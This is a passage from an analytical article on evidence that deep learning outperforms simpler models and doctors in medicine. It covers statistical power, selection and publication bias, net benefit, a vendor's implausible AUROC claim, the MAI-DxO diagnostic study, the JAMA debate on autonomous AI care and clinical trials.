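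Papers rarely report this overlap, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it by running five networks on 12 other imaging tasks. For classification, they used the median overlap, which was 67% of images. For segmentation, they used the correlation between the methods' scores.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 126 | 221 |
| Papers that used a significance test | 13% | 10% |
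| Median number of test images | 500 | 62 |
| Median lead over the second-ranked method | 0.01 in accuracy | 0.01 in overlap with the true outline |
| Papers with enough data for the calculation | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% | 25% |

These results show that 86% of the 43 classification papers lacked strong evidence for their claim, not that 86% of the claims are false. The estimate for any one paper is uncertain because its true overlap is unknown, but the overall pattern held when the researchers assumed higher or lower overlaps. The calculation also ignores selection, so if a team chose its method using the test images, the true probability of a false claim is higher than estimated.

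Supporting a lead of 0.01 would take at least eight times as many images in classification (about 4,000) and ten times as many in segmentation (about 620). Segmentation needs fewer images because each one gives a detailed score instead of a single right or wrong answer. The competing methods in such papers are usually other deep networks, so these results give more reason to doubt the latest improvements in deep learning than its lead over simpler models.

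Competitions provide a check on selection because entrants cannot see the final test results while they are still improving their models. Varoquaux and Cheplygina studied eight medical imaging competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best model. Each competition had a public test set, with scores that entrants could see, and a private one that decided the winner. The researchers compared two quantities:

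- the winner's lead over the model at the top 10% mark
- how much the change in score from the public to the private test set varied between models.

In five of the eight competitions, the variation was larger than the winner's lead. In a sixth, scores fell from the public to the private set by more than the winner's lead, a sign that teams had overfitted to the public scores. The winner's lead was larger than the noise in only two competitions. The method somewhat overstates the uncertainty of the final ranking because some of the variation comes from the public test set. It also compares only strong entries, so it does not show whether the winners were better than a basic model.

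### AUROCs just above round numbers

Papers often describe an AUROC above 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 as "good" or "excellent", which gives researchers a target. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, looked for signs that researchers adjust their analyses to reach these targets. They used software to extract 306,888 AUROC values from 96,986 PubMed abstracts, removed those that were confidence limits, and counted how many of the rest fell into each interval of 0.01. They then compared the counts with a smooth curve.

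White and colleagues found clearly more AUROCs than expected just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and fewer just below. Without selection, there is no obvious reason for AUROCs to cluster at round numbers. Rounding to one decimal place does not explain the pattern, because they excluded values reported that way. The pattern remained when they counted only the highest AUROC in each abstract.

Researchers can push a model's score over a threshold by trying different random seeds, removing patients whose outcomes are hard to predict, changing which outcome the model predicts or testing many sets of variables. Some may do this without realising that it biases the result. Journals could also cause the pattern by rejecting papers with lower scores. But White and colleagues found a similar pattern in *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for novelty or impact, and this suggests that much of the selection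 happens before submission.

The clustering is strong evidence of selection, but it does not show how large the exaggeration typically is, because moving results from 0.79 to 0.81 would be enough to produce it. The study also did not separate deep learning from other methods. Such selection widens the accuracy gap only when researchers work harder to get the new model over the threshold than they do for the baseline, and they have an obvious reason to do so.

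### Publication bias and spin

Publication bias can make a small lead look large. Suppose a network's true lead is 0.01, but only studies that find a statistically significant lead are published. With 50 deaths, 450 survivors and a correlation of 0.8, the average published lead would be 0.058. With ten times as many patients, it would be 0.020. This may help explain why the smallest surgical studies collected by Fukuyo and colleagues had the largest gaps.

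Scores for single models follow a similar pattern. *Prediction models for prolonged air leak after pulmonary surgery*, a 2026 review, found four models with an AUROC above 0.90, all from single-hospital studies of 82 to 539 patients. Models from two larger studies, of 30,926 and 6,236 patients, had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.68. The review attributes the pattern to overfitting, but it would also appear if small studies with low scores went unpublished.

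Standard tests for publication bias can mislead when applied to AUROCs. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia*, a 2026 meta-analysis of models for a facial pain disorder, reports highly significant publication bias because its AUROCs were not spread symmetrically around the average. But for the same sample size, an AUROC closer to 1 has a smaller standard error. With 50 patients in each group, the estimated standard error is 0.049 for an AUROC of 0.75 and 0.023 for one of 0.95. This alone can make the plot of results asymmetric. The meta-analysis's negative test statistic fits this explanation better than it fits the usual form of publication bias, in which the least precise studies report the highest scores.

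*Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 62 cancer studies from 2019 for spin, which is reporting that makes results look stronger than they are. None of the studies made a protocol available, so readers could not check which comparisons the researchers had planned. Thirteen included analyses that their methods sections did not mention, some of them comparisons with regression. One study reported only two of the five algorithms it had planned to develop, and another reported only the "most robust" of four models.

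In their discussion sections, 32 of the studies compared models they had developed themselves. None had named this comparison as an aim or calculated how many patients it would need, but 12 stated that machine learning had done better than regression. Studies also commonly compared their models with ones from earlier papers. Of the 32 that did so, 19 declared their own model better, but only one of the 32 had tested an earlier model on its own data. The rest relied on published scores from different patients.

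Readers often cannot tell from an abstract how much chance may have affected a result. *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2023) examined 152 machine-learning studies from across medicine. Of the 71 abstracts that gave an AUROC or similar measure, 53 gave no confidence interval or other indication of its precision. Researchers have since developed SPIN-PM, a checklist for spin in prediction studies. *Artificial Intelligence Prognostic Models for Healthcare‐Associated Infection Prediction*, a 2026 protocol for a review of intensive care models, includes plans to use it.

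### Whether small gains add up

A gain that is too small to detect can still be real. Ten successive improvements of 0.005 would raise the AUROC by 0.05, although a test on 500 patients would probably miss each of them. If researchers accepted only statistically significant improvements, they would discard much of this progress. In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, a rule that accepted a method only if its average lead was at least as large as a typical published improvement missed about 90% of meaningful improvements.

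Gains from selection do not add up across papers as real gains do. If ten papers each report a lead of 0.02 because they picked the best of several equally good versions, the tenth model is no better than the first. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by testing the oldest and newest methods on the same patients, whose data no team has used for development. Ten real gains of 0.005 would produce a gap of about 0.05, while gains from selection would produce none. With a correlation of 0.8, a test with about 90 deaths and 840 survivors would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05.

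Consistent results across many data sets would also be good evidence. If a network leads by an average of 0.02 on 12 separate test sets, each with 50 deaths and 450 survivors, the standard error of the average is 0.007 and the 95% interval is 0.006 to 0.034. This works only if the researchers choose the data sets in advance and report all the results.

Evidence on whether accuracy has improved over the years is mixed. Varoquaux and Cheplygina combined 478 studies that used brain scans to diagnose Alzheimer's disease or its early stages. Larger studies tended to report lower accuracy, as expected if small studies exaggerate it. But among studies with large samples, later ones reported higher accuracy than earlier ones, which suggests real progress, although the patients differed between studies. On the MIMIC-III intensive care benchmark, where the test patients stayed the same, Bellamy and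 colleagues found no significant improvement over time.

Some gaps are too large and consistent for chance to explain. In the 2026 surgical benchmark, the transformer beat logistic regression by at least 0.010 on every outcome. Even if only 1% of the 963,565 test patients had a given outcome, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.002 under the assumptions used here.

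## Claims of superior medical accuracy

A claim that a deep learning system is medically superior can mean that it predicts better than a simpler model, that it outperforms doctors, or that patients do better when hospitals use it. Each claim needs its own evidence. A network can reliably beat logistic regression by 0.02 in AUROC but change few treatment decisions, and a system can outperform doctors on written cases without improving patients' health.

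### From a better ranking to better decisions

Net benefit measures how much a model improves decisions by counting true and false alarms on one scale. If doctors act on any risk above a threshold $p_t$, then

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

where $TP$ is the number of patients above the threshold who have the outcome, $FP$ is the number above it who do not, and $n$ is the number of patients in total. The last fraction sets the cost of a false alarm. At a 10% threshold, like the one for ovarian tumours, that cost is one ninth of what a true alarm is worth.

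In this invented example, 80 of 1,000 patients have the outcome and the threshold is 10%:

| Strategy | True alarms | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 80 | 920 | −0.022 |
| Logistic regression | 60 | 180 | 0.040 |
| Neural network | 63 | 175 | 0.0436 |

The network gains 3.6 net true positives per 1,000 patients. Three come from the three more patients it detects, and about 0.6 comes from the five false alarms it avoids. The total gain is equivalent to avoiding 32 false alarms without missing any more patients. This is modest, since the regression already provides 92% of the network's net benefit.

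The value of that gain depends on how many patients the model covers. At a hospital with 20,000 such patients a year, the gain is about 71 net true positives. If the network cost $200,000 a year more to run than the regression, each net true positive would cost about $2,800 at that hospital and about $56,000 at one with 1,000 such patients a year. The running cost includes maintenance, and a network that uses the whole health record needs more of it than a regression on ten variables, because any change in how the hospital codes its tests can alter the network's inputs.

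Poor calibration can cancel the gain. Suppose the network ranks patients as before but doubles everyone's predicted odds. A patient with a true risk of 5.3% then gets a predicted risk of 10%, and doctors treat patients they would not treat if they knew the true risk. If 100 extra patients of every 1,000 cross the threshold and 7 of them have the outcome, there are 7 more true alarms and 93 more false ones. Net benefit falls by 3.3 per 1,000, which leaves the network almost level with the regression. Recalibration would fix this, but someone has to check the network's calibration first.

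A different threshold can also change which model is better. At a threshold of 50%, one false alarm cancels out the benefit of one true alarm, so a model that raises few alarms does well. Researchers therefore draw a decision curve, which plots net benefit over the range of thresholds that doctors might reasonably use. The difference also needs a confidence interval, because it amounts to only three more patients detected out of 80.

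### A vendor's figure of 99.5%

Prior Labs' *Transform healthcare decisions with TabPFN*, a page on the company's website, gives an unusually large accuracy gap. The task is to predict coronary heart disease within ten years for 4,000 patients from demographics, behaviour, medical history and vital signs. The reported AUROCs are:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| TabPFN, without tuning | 99.5% |
| Random forest | 82.8% |
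| CatBoost | 80.6% |
| LightGBM | 66.3% |
| XGBoost | 53.5% |

Published heart risk scores do much worse than 99.5%. The 2008 Framingham general cardiovascular score had a C-index of 0.76 in men and 0.79 in women. QRISK3, a British score, reached 0.86 in men and 0.88 in women, partly because its wide age range, 25 to 84, makes ranking easier. Both scores also cover strokes, so the comparison is approximate. If risk scores follow bell curves with equal spread in people with and without the outcome, an AUROC of 0.79 means the two groups' averages are 1.1 standard deviations apart. An AUROC of 0.995 would require a gap of 3.6 standard deviations. Unless heart disease was very rare in this group, the variables would have to determine almost completely who will develop it over the next decade.

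XGBoost's score of 53.5% is just as odd, because it is close to guessing and CatBoost, another boosted-tree model, scored 27 points higher on the same data. Age alone should predict heart disease better than that. If the people who later developed heart disease were on average 0.7 standard deviations older than the rest, age would give an AUROC of 0.69. In the independent comparison on twelve clinical tasks, most AUROC differences between TabPFN and established methods were within 0.02.

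Prior Labs concludes that healthcare providers can "confidently stratify cardiovascular risk" with the model. The page gives no data split, confidence interval or calibration, so the figures do not support that conclusion, and they also do not reveal what produced them. Several checks would help:

- **The scale.** For another data set, the same page reports a "normalized" score, meaning one that has been rescaled. If the heart disease figures were also rescaled, they would not be ordinary AUROCs and could not be compared with published scores.
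- **The split.** The usual leakage checks apply, especially for duplicated patients and for variables recorded after the prediction date.
- **The predictions.** An AUROC calculated from yes-or-no answers is usually lower than one calculated from probabilities, so all five models need the same treatment.
- **The baselines.** XGBoost and LightGBM should be tuned, and a logistic regression and an existing heart risk score should be added.
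- **The patients.** The company would need to state how many people developed heart disease and test the models on a second group of patients.

An analyst with the code and data could run most of these checks in an afternoon. TabPFN's good results on general benchmarks do not depend on this example.

### Comparisons with doctors

Doctors are a different kind of baseline, and their accuracy depends on what information and help they have. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a language-model system that diagnoses simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

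EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without textbooks and online references scored 22% on the hard cases. The system's lead was 61 percentage points over these physicians and 47 over physicians with references. About a quarter of the larger gap came from denying physicians the references they normally have.

An earlier version of the study, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describes the test in detail:

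1. The physician or AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient.
2. It asks questions or orders tests, and a language model with access to the full case file reveals only the findings requested. If the file lacks a result, this model invents a plausible one.
3. The physician or system commits to one diagnosis.
4. Another language model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more, meaning that treatment would remain largely unchanged, counts as correct.

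The 21 physicians in this version, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, used the same text interface as the AI. They averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines because the published cases are online. This was a sensible precaution, but it made the physicians' task less realistic. A generalist would also refer many such patients to a specialist. The 2026 study relaxed the ban on references but still compared the system with individual physicians rather than specialist teams.

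These conditions do not fully account for the system's 47-point lead, which is far too large to be chance. The system did about as well on the most recent cases, most of which appeared after the underlying language models' training data had been collected. The automated grading does not seem to have favoured the system either. Doctors who regraded a sample of 112 diagnoses disagreed with the automated grade on five, and thought it too strict in four of those.

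Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy came from its underlying language model, OpenAI's o3, which scored 78.6% by itself while ordering tests costing $7,850 per case. MAI-DxO had o3 play five roles, including one that argued against the leading diagnosis and one that vetoed poor-value tests. One version scored 79.9% at $2,396 per case, and a more expensive one scored 85.5% at $7,184.

The hard cases included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 patients in a clinic had a rare serious disease, a system that recognised 83% of them but wrongly suggested such a disease in 5% of the others would produce about 8 true alarms and 50 false ones. The typical emergency cases in the 2026 study partly address this concern, and their results also strongly favoured the system. Microsoft now plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system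 and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

To work up a case, MAI-DxO chooses which information to collect and names one disease out of thousands, which logistic regression cannot do. The registry comparisons tested a different task, estimating one risk from a fixed set of variables. Microsoft's result is therefore consistent with the near-ties between deep learning and simpler models in those comparisons, and it does not show that a neural network would predict deaths in a surgical registry better than logistic regression.

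### Whether doctors should check the AI

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors went further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. They also argue that AI alone will probably provide better care in these tasks than doctors and AI together, because doctors who correct the AI will introduce their own errors. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), they expect such systems to be ready for some real medical work by 2030.

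The argument about joint care is easy to state exactly. Let $a$ be the share of cases the AI gets right, $c$ the share of its errors that a doctor corrects, and $w$ the share of its correct answers that the doctor wrongly overturns. Together they get the following share right:

$$a + c(1-a) - wa$$

The doctor improves the result only if $c/w$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$, so as AI improves, doctors have to become much more selective about when to overrule it. Suppose a doctor corrects 30% of the AI's errors ($c = 0.3$) and overturns 5% of its correct answers ($w = 0.05$). If the AI is right in 80% of cases ($a = 0.8$), the doctor raises accuracy to 82%. If the AI is right in 95%, the same doctor lowers it to about 92%.

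The formula makes the argument plausible, but $c$ and $w$ have to be measured in real clinics. A doctor who sees that a patient looks grey and breathless has information that a text-based system lacks, and may overrule the system mainly when it is wrong.

Doctors objected to the article's evidence. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), citing *Wired*, reports that Whyte also said some of the cited studies were only simulations and some contradicted the article's conclusions. Emanuel replied that the article is a prediction about AI four years from now. That is a fair defence of the forecast, and AI has been improving quickly, but it does not support the claim that AI already outperforms doctors with real patients.

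Both sides have interests at stake. The American Medical Association represents physicians. Fitt Insider notes that co-author Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and co-author Neal Khosla runs the healthcare company Curai Health.

### Whether patients do better

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a physician's reply to the *JAMA* article, Ranji argues that better performance on measurable steps, such as choosing tests, does not necessarily mean better care. He cites *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) treated 9,691 patients. About half of the officers used AI Consult, a language model built into the patient record. It checks decisions as staff enter them and shows a green, yellow or red signal (*AI-based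 Clinical Decision Support*, 2025).

The AI improved the records. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that reviewers judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

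The adjusted result is in the opposite direction from the raw percentages. One likely reason is that the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. Ranji writes that the AI did not affect treatment failure, but the data don't establish this, because the interval includes both a slight increase and a reduction of almost half. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. The tool cost about four US cents per patient, so even a modest benefit could be worthwhile.

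The trial also offers some support for the *JAMA* argument. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the panel considered their decisions justified in 28%. Clinicians may have lost some of the benefit by ignoring good advice. No patients received care from the AI alone, so the trial cannot show whether such care would have been better or worse.

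Evidence on patient outcomes is rare for AI devices already on sale. HealthDay describes an analysis by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues in *PLOS Digital Health* of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to December 2025:

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
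| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes, such as death or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

The researchers quoted in The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* said that even those three evaluations had modest samples. The main reason for the shortage is that the FDA does not usually require such trials. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, most devices enter the market because the manufacturer shows that they are much like a product already on sale. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, therefore treats authorisation and clinical validation as separate matters.

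The other 1,354 devices may still help patients. The search covered a US trial register and a database of medical papers, so it could have missed trials registered elsewhere. Many devices also have narrow uses, such as measuring the size of a heart chamber, for which a trial with deaths as the outcome would make little sense. But a company that says its device saves lives needs evidence from such a trial, and FDA authorisation does not provide it.

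Deep learning's best trial evidence comes from medical images. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) calls more accurate image reading AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far and notes that randomised trials have validated it. In one strong example, the Swedish MASAI trial, about 106,000 women were randomly assigned to have their mammograms read with or without AI support. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a deep learning system scored each mammogram, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores.

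AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. The false-positive rate was similar (1.5% and 1.4%), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and are often ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the lighter workload led to many more missed cancers. The trial has not shown a reduction in deaths. It tested radiologists working with AI, so it is also a case of the combination doing better than doctors alone.

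A positive trial does not show that a hospital needed deep learning instead of a simpler model. For mammograms this hardly matters, because no simpler model reads them as well. For patient tables it does. In the net benefit example, suppose that treatment prevents the outcome in one in five of the patients a model correctly flags, and that without a model nobody gets the treatment:

| Care | Outcomes per 1,000 patients |
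|---|---|
| No model | 80 |
| Logistic regression | 68 |
| Neural network | 67.4 |

A trial would need about 6,700 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the network's benefit over no model, and about 2.8 million per group for the same chance of detecting its benefit over the regression. Nobody will run a trial that large, so the choice between the two models has to rest on net benefit, calibration and cost, measured on the same patients. A company could truthfully report that its network reduced deaths in a randomised trial, even though a regression would have achieved nearly all of the reduction.

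### What the reporting standards require

Two standards help readers judge claims about prediction models. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist of 27 items that applies equally to regression and machine learning. It asks researchers to report:

- where the patients came from and how they were selected
- how and when the outcome and the predictors were measured
- how the sample size was decided and missing data were handled
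- how each model was built and tuned
- how accurate the model was, with confidence intervals, including in important subgroups
- whether the protocol, data, code and model are available, and who funded the work.

Researchers following the checklist also explain why they chose their performance measures, such as calibration and clinical usefulness, and how they compared models. To follow it for the heart disease example, Prior Labs would need to report the data split, the number of people who developed heart disease and the settings of all five models. Marketing pages don't have to follow the checklist, but a hospital can ask for the same information before buying.

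TRIPOD+AI covers reporting, so a paper can satisfy every item and still describe a poor model. Reviewers can use PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, to judge the work itself. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers also judge whether the study's patients and setting match the ones they want to use the model for. A study that tested a network only on patients from one intensive care unit could have a sound analysis but be a poor match for a general ward.

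Neither standard sets a minimum AUROC or requires a randomised trial. A separate guideline, CONSORT-AI, covers the reporting of trials used to support claims about patient outcomes. Under this guideline, researchers should state which version of the system they tested, how staff used its output and what happened when it made errors.
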